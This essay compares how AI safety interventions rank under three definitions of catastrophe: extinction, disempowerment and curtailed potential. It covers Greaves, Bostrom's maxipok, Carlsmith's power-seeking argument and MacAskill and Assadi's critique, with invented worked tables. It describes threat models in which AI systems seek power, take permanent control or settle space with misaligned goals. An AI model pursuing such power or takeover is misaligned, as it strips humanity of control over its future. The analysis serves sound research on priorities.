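# Ranking AI Safety Interventions When the Definition of Catastrophe Is in Dispute

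## Three definitions of AI catastrophe and the task of ranking

AI safety work aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. It includes research on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, drafting licensing rules and treaties, and campaigning for a pause in development. Money and political attention are limited, so governments and philanthropists have to rank these efforts. An obvious way is by how much each lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but this works only if everyone means the same thing by "catastrophe". For example, a world authority with the power to inspect every laboratory and data centre might prevent human extinction but also make a permanent tyranny more likely. People who count only extinction as a catastrophe will want such an authority, but people who also count permanent tyranny may not.

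Three definitions of AI catastrophe cover most of the dispute. Under the extinction definition, only the premature end of humanity counts. Under the disempowerment definition, humanity's permanent loss of control over its future also counts, whether or not people survive. Under the curtailed-potential definition, any permanent loss of most of the future's potential value counts, including through stagnation or permanently bad institutions.

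### Extinction

Even extinction needs a careful definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) starts from "the extinction of the human species" and finds two problems with it. Humanity will eventually end whatever anyone does, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe. And the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss if people evolve or change themselves into something else with the intelligence and capacity for well-being that made humans special, wherever these successors live. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

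Under that wording, Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life would survive even if sentient AI systems killed every human and went on to flourish. Greaves accepts that such a replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead reserves the phrase "AI extinction risk" for the biological extinction of humans. A workable middle course is to define "humanity" as humans and whatever successors they choose to become, so that killing everyone counts as extinction but gradual self-modification does not.

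The extinction definition also leaves out some appalling events, such as a nuclear war that kills 99% of people. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a passage in which Derek Parfit compares such a war with peace and with a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a larger gap between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because extinction also removes all later history, perhaps a billion years of it. Anyone who finds that persuasive has a reason to single out extinction, but the same reason applies to events that destroy humanity's future and leave people alive.

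### Disempowerment

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three harms people might suffer from AI systems. In *domination*, the systems hold illegitimate power over people. In *incapacitation*, people lose the capacity to build decent lives, with food, shelter and friendships. In *disenfranchisement*, humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The disempowerment definition corresponds to permanent disenfranchisement, which could happen to a population that is well fed and free in its daily life.

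Humanity could be disenfranchised without a war with machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slow route, in which AI displaces human labour and thinking in one area after another until the systems that society runs on no longer depend on people or respond to them. It is less clear whether rule by a human dictator should count. Disenfranchisement as Bales defines it does not cover a world run on the whims of one person, because a human being is still deciding. One could reasonably reply that humanity has lost control if a single ruler holds all of it.

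Whether disempowerment is always a disaster is also open to dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) holds that many of the senses of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes could fall well short of existential catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith breaks the argument for AI risk into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it. The first five end with AI systems permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity by 2070, and their probabilities multiply to about 5.4%. He gives the last premise, that this would be an existential catastrophe, 95%, which brings the total to about 5.1%. (He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the systems in charge would make something good of the future,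 perhaps because they were conscious and happy or shared some human aims. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about this premise.

Carlsmith is concerned only with unintended disempowerment. He thinks it may eventually be right to share power with AI systems, if humanity knowingly chooses to. The disempowerment definition follows him and excludes deliberate, informed sharing of power.

### Curtailed potential

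The broadest definition is based on Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to bring about "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He sorts these risks into four classes using the concept of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

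- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives and never gets there. Civilisation may collapse without recovering, level off, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so that it achieves only a small part of the possible value. His examples include a rich and capable world of machines that have no conscious experience.
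- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Bostrom's scheme has no separate class for AI takeover. Because he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, a takeover will often count as a flawed realisation. He also points out that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, whereas identifying a flawed realisation or a ruination requires a judgement about what is valuable. The three definitions of catastrophe differ in the same way, since we can check whether people are alive without a theory of the good, but we need one to judge whether most of the future's value has been lost.

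Greaves asks what it would mean to lose that value, and when to judge whether it has been lost. If the judgment is made afterwards, an existential catastrophe is any event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Nobody can then be certain beforehand which events qualify, since a dictatorship that looks permanent may turn out to be brief. Helping a stranger across the road could also qualify, because it slightly changes who will later be born, and one of those people might found a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds this odd but does not think it defeats the definition.

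Judging beforehand, by expected value (the average over possible futures, each multiplied by its probability), avoids the oddity. Leaving aside some details about the probabilities, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V] - E[V_C] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E[V_X])$$

Here $E[V]$ is the expected value of how things will go, $E[V_C]$ is that value if *C* happens, and $E[V_X]$ is that value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α has to be large; Greaves thinks that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. Her preferred definition also requires permanence and refers to "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". It also distinguishes causing a catastrophe from revealing one. If a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, the catastrophe was the takeover, and the public's later discovery is only bad news about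 it.

Bostrom and others use the word "potential", which could mean the best future still possible. Greaves tests this reading with a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. Suppose that the future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover, that the regime is worth nothing, and that its fall would restore everything. The best possible future is still worth 100, so on this reading nothing has been lost. But the expected value has dropped to 1, so the takeover is a catastrophe by the formula. Another reading ties potential to what humanity would achieve by following the best possible policy, but many scenarios are feared because people in them would not follow anything like it. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same thing as expected value.

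### Where extinction is the wrong yardstick

The formula measures every loss against extinction, and Greaves acknowledges that this assumes extinction would be a great loss. Some views in population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, give little weight to the loss of people who would never have been born. Others put relief of suffering so far ahead of happiness that an early end to humanity may not be bad. Some people also think extinction would be a net gain because of what humans do to other animals. If someone thinks the expected future is worth 10 units less than immediate extinction, the right-hand side of the formula becomes negative, and an event that changes nothing counts as a catastrophe. Greaves notes that such people may still dread a permanent totalitarian regime, but they need a different benchmark for calling it a catastrophe, and she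 leaves open what that should be.

The definitions differ most over futures of vast suffering. Bostrom mentions in a note that some theories of value recognise states much worse than death, but he sets aside the risks of such states, which he describes as having "hellish severity". *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats suffering catastrophes as a separate category that overlaps with the others. The curtailed-potential definition includes a permanent world of torment but counts it in the same way as extinction. Someone who thinks such a world is far worse than extinction will want to keep the two apart, because they would see great harm in an intervention that replaced some risk of extinction with an equal risk of torment, even though the total chance of catastrophe stayed the same.

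### How the definitions nest

Extinction counts as a catastrophe under all three definitions, partly by convention. People who no longer exist control nothing, although Bales allows for an exception if AI systems carry out a plan that humans left behind. The disempowerment definition explicitly includes extinction, so this exception doesn't affect it. The curtailed-potential definition follows Bostrom, who counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if it would be fairly benign under some theory of value. The two wider definitions agree less closely on some other outcomes.

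| Outcome | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Curtailed-potential definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| AI systems take permanent control, people live on, and the future holds little of value | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| AI systems take permanent control and fill the future with lives well worth living | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
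| One human ruler uses AI to hold permanent power over a miserable world | Does not count | Disputed | Counts |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers, with no AI in control | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Civilisation collapses and then recovers fully | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

The probability of catastrophe under either wider definition is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction. But an intervention can lower the risk of extinction while raising the risk of the other outcomes in a wider definition by more, so it can look good under the extinction definition and bad under the wider one.

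### Being unsure what counts

Uncertainty about whether an outcome is a catastrophe may be about facts, such as whether AI systems will seek power, whether anyone could take that power back, or whether a given regime would last forever. Evidence can help answer these questions, even if it is hard to find.

A person may know all the facts and still be unsure what matters. Bostrom gives the example of an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other effect on any being that matters morally. Someone unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake could not settle the question by learning more ecology. Bostrom argues that this person still has a reason to prefer that the event not happen, since it might be bad and is certainly not good. He leaves open how exactly to act on this kind of moral doubt, and most rules for ranking interventions are attempts to answer that question.

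Finally, the doubt may be only about what a word means. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, that could include a world in which nobody is left to regain it, though it was probably meant to cover milder cases too. The *Playbook* itself uses "strict" loss of control only for the uncontainable extreme, notably extinction. Two readers who interpret the phrase differently may agree about every fact and every value, and they can end the disagreement by saying what they mean. A foundation whose charter commits it to preventing "catastrophe" has a harder task, because it must find out what its founders meant, but that is still a question of fact.

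The kinds of doubt often occur together. Carlsmith gives 95% to the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and the remaining 5% reflects doubt about both what AI systems would want and how good a world run by them would be. The wording of a definition can also change what people with different values disagree about. As Greaves observes, they will agree on which events qualify under a descriptive definition but disagree about how bad those events are. Under an evaluative definition, they agree that catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events are catastrophes.

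So we can't settle which definition of catastrophe is correct by consulting a dictionary. But a definition can be correct in the sense that matters for choosing, which is that it picks out the outcomes people have most reason to avoid. The extinction definition is correct in this sense if nothing short of extinction is nearly as bad. Defining catastrophe this way draws a sharp line between outcomes that differ by degree, and deciding where to draw it involves a lot of choice, since α can be set at 50% or 90%. The line is still useful because some rules need one, such as Bostrom's maxipok, the rule that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

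### Interventions, baselines and weights

An *intervention* is any action that someone could take to change the risk of an AI catastrophe, such as funding a research programme, passing a law or signing a treaty. The *baseline* is what happens if no intervention is made, with companies still building AI systems and governments still reacting to them. (Greaves uses the same word for the scenario of immediate and painless extinction against which she measures losses.) An intervention's value under a given definition of catastrophe is how much it reduces the risk of that catastrophe compared with the baseline. If the risk of extinction is 10% on the baseline and 8% with a treaty in place, the treaty's value under the extinction definition is two percentage points. Its value under each of the other definitions will be different, and may be negative.

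A *weight* is a person's credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, that a definition is the one that captures what matters. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that only extinction belongs in a class of its own gives the extinction definition a weight of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 between the remaining two. The weights sum to 1 even though the outcomes overlap. Human extinction is a catastrophe under all three definitions, but at most one of them draws the line in the right place. A weight also doesn't measure how likely an outcome is. A person can be nearly sure that permanent stagnation would be as bad as extinction, and so give the curtailed-potential definition a weight close to 1, while thinking that stagnation will almost certainly never happen.

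## How an intervention changes sign between definitions

### Moving probability across a line

An intervention makes some outcomes less likely and others more likely, and the outcomes that become more likely may also be bad. For example, a treaty that halts AI development worldwide would let people prosper in some of the worlds where AI would otherwise have killed everyone. In others, the halt would last forever and civilisation would stagnate. The treaty may also prevent some good futures, if people would have managed AI safely without it and now never get the benefits.

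Suppose the treaty lowers the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points and the chance of a good future by 2, and all 5 points go to permanent stagnation with people still in charge. Under the extinction definition, the treaty removes 3 points of risk. The same is true under the disempowerment definition, because people keep control during the stagnation. The curtailed-potential definition also counts stagnation as a catastrophe, so under it the treaty adds 5 points of risk and removes 3, a net increase of 2.

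People who disagree about this treaty may agree on every forecast. Under any one definition, an intervention's value depends only on how much it changes the total probability of the outcomes that definition counts as catastrophes. Moving 3 percentage points of probability from extinction to stagnation is therefore progress under the extinction definition, but it has no value under the curtailed-potential definition, which counts both outcomes as catastrophes. The sign can reverse only if one definition counts an outcome that another leaves out, and the intervention changes the probability of that outcome enough to outweigh its other effects. An intervention that only moved probability from extinction to good futures would have the same value under all three definitions.

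### Superintelligence for people now alive

Published arguments also reverse an intervention's sign by changing whose losses count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities if only the interests of people now alive matter, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He had earlier found that from an impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. Delay looks worse from the person-affecting perspective because 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

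His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. The threshold depends on how much life there is to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, and if those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would be 67%.

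The risk $x$ in this model is the risk of extinction. Bostrom notes that the tolerable probability of launching a *misaligned* superintelligence, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might be as high as 100%, because it might not kill everyone. But if it took permanent control, the launch would be a certain catastrophe under the disempowerment definition.

A choice between now and never leaves out waiting, so he adds a model in which safety work lowers the risk year by year. People face a yearly death rate of $m_0 = 1/40$ before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one. The risk of launching starts at $p_0$ and shrinks at a rate $r$, so after $t$ years it is $p_0e^{-rt}$. Expected remaining life with a launch in year $t$ is

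$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the life they can expect afterwards, multiplied by the chance that they live to see the launch and that it succeeds. The sum is largest at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

or at $t=0$ if this is negative. It follows that the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$, however high it was at the start. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results.

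| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays are longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting gains little when the work is very slow, and the risk is soon low when it is very fast.

In the model, delaying a launch by 50 years can be an excellent intervention under the extinction definition and a harmful one by Bostrom's measure. Suppose that safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The delay then cuts the chance of extinction from 50% to about 4%, if nothing else wipes humanity out in the meantime. But it also cuts the expected remaining life of people now alive from 700 years to about 414, because most of them would die before the launch.

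The best date to launch superintelligence also depends on other assumptions. If each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, the best date is later. Giving priority to the worst off makes it earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A treatment for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would make long delays much less harmful.

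The more detailed models divide the wait into the time until developers can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) and a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. Under many settings, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

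He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire, some of which would produce outcomes that the extinction definition ignores. Governments might build strong systems of control to enforce the pause, which might make the world more totalitarian. A short moratorium might become a permanent ban. He thinks the danger depends on who pauses. A leading company that uses its head start to work on safety can pause only until a rival catches up. A tightly enforced global prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because it leaves nowhere for development to continue.

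Bostrom's results depend heavily on counting only people now alive. The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations, whom he cares about. He also doubts that most people see their own interests this way, and expects they would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Before anyone takes such a gamble, he wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without having to defend it as advice.

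Bostrom states the restriction early in the paper and again in its conclusions, where he adds that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself. Haggstrom grants that the restriction is explicit but objects to Bostrom publishing the case for people now alive first and leaving the impersonal perspective for later.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors live for 1,400 years in either case. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations will think the gamble worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. Yet hardly anyone would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live longer. This suggests that most people care about something the model leaves out,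 though it doesn't show that the life expectancies are wrong. The model also omits fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude.

### When survival brings the risk of suffering

Suffering-focused views, which put relieving suffering ahead of happiness, give those fates priority. People who hold these views worry most about *suffering risks*, which are futures with suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history, most likely because a civilisation has spread through space. They can still value happiness. By one rough estimate, someone has enough reason to prioritise these risks if they think preventing extreme suffering is 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

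Human extinction would rule out many of these futures, because nobody from Earth would settle space. Preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic therefore increases suffering risks by making space settlement more likely, but it also reduces them by avoiding a catastrophe whose survivors might rebuild civilisation with worse values or more dangerous politics. One suffering-focused estimate gives humanity an 80 to 90% chance of recovering from such a catastrophe and settling space later, so preventing it would add only 10 to 20 percentage points to the chance of settlement.

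The estimate comes with a tentative judgement that these extra points do more harm than the avoided catastrophe would have done. If so, reducing extinction risk from nuclear and biological weapons would be slightly bad from a suffering-focused viewpoint. That conclusion depends on the difference between two quantities that nobody knows well, and a small change in either could reverse it. The case against work that only helps humanity recover after a collapse is a little clearer, because such work makes settlement more likely when the civilisation doing the settling may be in a worse state than today's.

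AI is an exception because an AI system that killed everyone might go on to settle space in pursuit of its own goals, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave Earth without a civilisation. The AI system could create suffering, for example by running detailed simulations of evolution, building vast numbers of sentient programs to do its work, or fighting other AI systems. An aligned system with some concern for suffering would avoid much of this while giving up little of its other aims. So alignment research is probably good from a suffering-focused viewpoint, and efforts to prevent a race between AI developers look good too.

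Suffering-focused writers worry that alignment work could produce a near miss, a system with almost the goals its makers wanted. An AI with random goals would have no particular reason to create minds, but one trying to fill the universe with happy minds might create enormous numbers of miserable ones if it misunderstood happiness. A hostile AI could also threaten a well-meaning AI with whatever that AI's makers most feared. These writers therefore prefer methods that do less harm when they fail, such as keeping a system open to correction before anyone tries to give it a complete set of human values.

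They do not conclude that anyone should raise the risk of extinction. They see strong reasons to cooperate with people whose values differ from theirs, and a suffering-focused view that also gives weight to people now alive can make preventing extinction a priority.

### If other civilisations would settle space instead

Riché, who has written essays on alien civilisations and long-term priorities, thinks that if humanity went extinct, aliens might settle the space humans would have settled. People who think extinction would be an enormous loss often assume that this space would stay empty. Riché treats humanity and alien species as random draws from all the intelligent civilisations with the potential to settle space. If aliens settled most of the space humans would have and did about as much good with it, human extinction would be a much smaller loss than it seems.

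His estimate is that other civilisations would recover 84% of the resources that humanity would have used, and he assumes that they would create 90% as much value from each unit. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of about 75%, so that only a quarter of the value is lost if humanity never settles space. He also assumes that value simply adds up across lives, that a civilisation with aligned AI is worth 1, and that a misaligned AI which settles space is worth 0. Let $S$ be the probability that a civilisation or AI system from Earth settles space, $a$ the probability that it is aligned if it does, and $C$ the expected value of what others would do with the resources if it doesn't. The expected value of the future is then

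$$U = S\,a + (1-S)\,C$$

Riché sets $C$ at 0.75 times the current value of $a$ and holds it fixed, because work on Earth doesn't change what aliens do. A small increase in $S$ is therefore worth $a - C$, or a quarter of $a$. If nobody else were going to settle space, $C$ would be zero and the same increase would be worth four times as much, but the value of raising $a$ would stay the same.

Preventing extinction thus loses three quarters of its value, while stopping a misaligned AI from settling space gains value. In an otherwise empty universe, a misaligned AI that settled space would do no harm on these assumptions, because both outcomes would be worth 0. In a crowded universe, it would take resources from civilisations that might have used them well. The table compares four kinds of work on this basis. It assumes that AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, that a misaligned AI has a 50%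 chance of settling space, and that probabilities close to 0 or 1 are harder to change. The scores are percentages of the best option's value.

| Aim of the work | No one else settles space | Others recover 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction from nuclear and biological weapons | 56 | 14 |
| Make a misaligned AI less likely to settle space | 0 | 56 |
| Make it likelier that whatever settles space is aligned | 100 | 100 |
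| Split effort equally between survival and alignment | 78 | 57 |

If the chance of alignment is only 1%, the pattern is similar. Preventing extinction falls from 26 to 6, and stopping a misaligned AI from settling space rises from 0 to 19.

At a ratio of 75%, preventing extinction still has some value. It becomes harmful if the ratio is above 100%, meaning other civilisations would be expected to do better with humanity's share than humanity would. Riché's speculative 80% interval for how well they would use each unit, compared with humanity, runs from 0.25 to 2, so he can't rule this out. Some projects could become harmful at a lower ratio. For example, an early misaligned AI might be strong enough to kill everyone but too weak to spread through space. If people stop it without learning how to align its successors, they may only allow a later misaligned AI to spread. Riché says this could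 apply to methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems, though he thinks a reversal there is unlikely.

A critic might ask whether this argument makes releasing a misaligned AI harmless, since the AI would be just one more civilisation taking over. Riché answers that alien civilisations also have a chance of aligning their AI, so a system already known to be misaligned would be a worse successor than the average alien civilisation. A harder objection is that people can influence what humanity does with space but not what aliens do. He replies that his claim is about expected value, and that we know too little to say whether a human future would be better or worse than an alien one.

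That reply relies heavily on ignorance. Nobody has ever observed an alien civilisation, and the 84% figure also depends on a form of evidential decision theory in which people treat their own choice as evidence about what exact copies of them elsewhere will choose. If the numbers are right, though, human extinction would destroy about a quarter of the value at stake. The curtailed-potential definition requires the loss of most of that value, so extinction would count as a catastrophe under it only by convention.

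### The worked table

These cases are awkward for comparing decision rules because they mix disagreements about values with disagreements about AI, space and history. A small invented example is easier to work with. It has four interventions, plus the option of doing nothing, and uses the three definitions of catastrophe. The numbers are made up and are not estimates of real effects. Nobody has measured how a halt in AI development would change the risk of extinction.

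In the baseline, the risk of catastrophe is 12% under the extinction definition, 20% under the disempowerment definition and 30% under the curtailed-potential definition. For simplicity, the example excludes cases where AI systems take permanent control and then fill the future with good lives. Every extinction then also counts as disempowerment, and every case of disempowerment also counts as curtailed potential.

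The *long halt* is a worldwide ban on building more capable AI, with no end date. The *pause* is the same ban, but it lapses on a set date unless governments renew it. *Open release* means developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or modify the models. *Interpretability research* studies what happens inside AI systems. Each entry is the reduction in risk from the intervention, in percentage points, and a negative entry means the intervention adds risk.

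| Intervention | Extinction | Disempowerment | Curtailed potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | 8 | 4 | −6 |
| Pause with an end date | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Open release | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| Interpretability research | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The long halt is the best option under the first two definitions and the worst under the third. Open release is the worst under the extinction definition and the best under the curtailed-potential one. The pause has the same sign as the long halt under each definition, but its effects are smaller. Interpretability research helps a little under every definition.

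An intervention can make extinction less likely and still make a category that includes extinction more likely. The next table shows how by dividing the future into four outcomes that don't overlap and giving the probability of each, in per cent, under each option.

| Intervention | Extinction | Disempowerment with survivors | Other loss of potential | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 12 | 8 | 10 | 70 |
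| Long halt | 4 | 12 | 20 | 64 |
| Pause with an end date | 8 | 10 | 13 | 69 |
| Open release | 16 | 2 | 7 | 75 |
| Interpretability research | 11 | 8 | 10 | 71 |

The long halt moves 8 points of probability from extinction and 6 from futures without a catastrophe. In the example, 4 of these 14 points go to futures in which secret AI projects end in a takeover that leaves people alive, and 10 go to permanent stagnation or to a tyranny that grows out of enforcing the ban. The total risk after the halt is 4% under the extinction definition, 16% under the disempowerment definition and 36% under the curtailed-potential definition. These totals still rise from the narrowest definition to the widest because the definitions are nested. But nesting fixes only the order of the totals, so an intervention can lower one while raising another.

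Open release works the other way round. More people can misuse a powerful model once its weights are public, which adds 4 points of extinction risk in the example. Wide access also makes it harder for a single AI system or ruler to gain permanent control, so disempowerment with survivors falls by 6 points and other losses of potential fall by 3. The disempowerment definition counts both extinction and disempowerment with survivors, so its entry for open release is 6 − 4 = 2. The extinction definition counts only the added extinction risk, so its entry is −4.

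## Maxipok and the acceptable outcome

### Bostrom's rule

The simplest way to rank the options in the worked table is to settle on one definition of catastrophe and choose whatever makes that catastrophe least likely. Bostrom proposed a rule of this form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called it maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", which he defined as any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He restated it in 2013 in almost the same words, with "catastrophe" in place of "disaster".

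The argument for maxipok depends on how many people could live in the future. Bostrom supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That allows at least $10^{16}$ lives of normal length, even if nobody settles space. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then save $10^{16}\times10^{-8}$ lives in expectation, which is a hundred million. He assumes that lives are usually worth living, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place. In a 2003 paper on the "astronomical waste" of delaying technology, he had already argued that utilitarians with views like these should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

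In both his 2002 and 2013 papers, Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best, not a complete guide to morality, because people have moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. He means it to help altruists set priorities, since he worries that they will otherwise spend scarce money and effort on projects that feel good and achieve little. In the 2002 paper he adds that work on existential risk gives people less of that good feeling, because the danger is abstract and isn't yet hurting anyone.

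Under maxipok, all outcomes are either acceptable or unacceptable, and differences within each group don't matter. Bostrom calls it "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning that good enough counts as success. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action removes all risk of sudden extinction, so the worst case is always extinction, and he jokes that people who followed maximin would all start partying. People who follow maxipok instead try to make the worst case less likely.

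### Drawing the line

Applying maxipok requires deciding which outcomes are acceptable. The next table gives the percentage probability of an acceptable outcome for each option in the worked table under each definition of catastrophe.

| Option | Extinction | Disempowerment | Curtailed potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | 96 | 84 | 64 |
| Pause with an end date | 92 | 82 | 69 |
| Open release | 84 | 82 | 75 |
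| Interpretability research | 89 | 81 | 71 |
| No action | 88 | 80 | 70 |

A follower of maxipok would choose the long halt under the extinction and disempowerment definitions and open release under the curtailed-potential definition. The curtailed-potential definition follows Bostrom's own, so maxipok as he meant it favours open release here. Someone who applies maxipok only to extinction would choose the long halt, which Bostrom's version ranks last. Interpretability research never ranks first, though it helps under all three definitions.

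People who agree on the curtailed-potential definition can still disagree about how much value a future has to lose before it counts as a catastrophe. Suppose that in the worked example, extinction and disempowerment leave nothing of value, while futures with some other loss of potential keep 40% of the value of a good future. If losing more than half counts as a catastrophe, these 40% futures are unacceptable, and open release is best, with a 75% chance of an acceptable outcome. If only losing more than 90% counts, they are acceptable, and the long halt is best, with an 84% chance.

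On these numbers, the long halt has the lowest expected value of the five options. If a good future is worth 100 points, the halt gives a 64% chance of 100 points and a 20% chance of 40, for an expected value of 72. Doing nothing gives 74 and open release 77.8. With the line at 90%, a follower of maxipok would still choose the halt, because under that rule a future worth 40 points counts the same as one worth 100.

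### Two ways an action can help

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi turn this kind of case into a general argument against maxipok. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the long-term effects of today's most important decisions matter most. But they argue that people can improve the long-term future in other ways than by preventing existential catastrophe.

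They split the value of an action into two parts. Let $P_x$ be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if someone takes action $x$, and let $K_x$ be the expected value of the future given that none happens. $P_b$ and $K_b$ are the same quantities on the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the expected value of the future after action $x$ is $P_xK_x$. The gain over the baseline is

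$$\Delta EV_x = P_xK_x - P_bK_b = (P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

Adding and subtracting $P_xK_b$ gives the second form. MacAskill and Assadi call $(P_x-P_b)K_b$ the action's *existential impact*, the part that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call $P_x(K_x-K_b)$ its *trajectory impact*, the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok includes only existential impact.

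The split explains what went wrong with the long halt when the line was at 90%. In the baseline, an acceptable outcome had an 80% chance and was worth 92.5 points on average. The next table gives each option's gain over the baseline in points.

| Intervention | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | 3.7 | −5.7 | −2.0 |
| Pause with an end date | 1.85 | −1.65 | 0.2 |
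| Open release | 1.85 | 1.95 | 3.8 |
| Interpretability research | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.0 |

The long halt makes acceptable futures more likely but worse on average, because it replaces many of the good ones with stagnation. The pause and open release have the same existential impact, so a follower of maxipok would be indifferent between them, even though open release is worth 19 times as much in total.

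MacAskill and Assadi's own example has no stagnation in it. In *Strong World Government*, small terrorist groups can make biological weapons that would kill everyone, and the world's governments are deciding whether to merge into a single powerful one. If they merge, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. The merger also makes the world less diverse and locks in more authoritarian control, which lowers the value of civilisation by 5% at every later time. If a future without the merger or a catastrophe is worth 1, the merger's impact is

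$$(1-0.99)\cdot1 + 1\cdot(0.95-1) = 0.01-0.05 = -0.04$$

The merger does more harm than good, but it is still the better choice under maxipok, because a world that keeps 95% of its value is well inside the acceptable range.

The example depends on its numbers. A merger that removes a risk entirely is worthwhile if the risk is larger than the share of value lost by merging. If terrorists had a 10% chance of killing everyone, merging would be right even if it lost 5% of all later value. But maxipok gives the same advice in both cases. If only a loss of more than half the future's value counted as a catastrophe, a follower of the rule would accept a permanent loss of 49% to remove a 1% risk of extinction.

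### Are likely futures all or nothing?

Maxipok would be safe if futures like the one under the world government hardly ever occurred. Bostrom suggested something like this in a 2013 reply to a critic, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones", and less useful when many roughly equally likely scenarios vary continuously in value. MacAskill and Assadi call the sharp split Dichotomy. They define it precisely as the claim that, whatever anyone does, the value that intelligent life from Earth adds to the universe is almost certain to be close to either zero or some very high figure.

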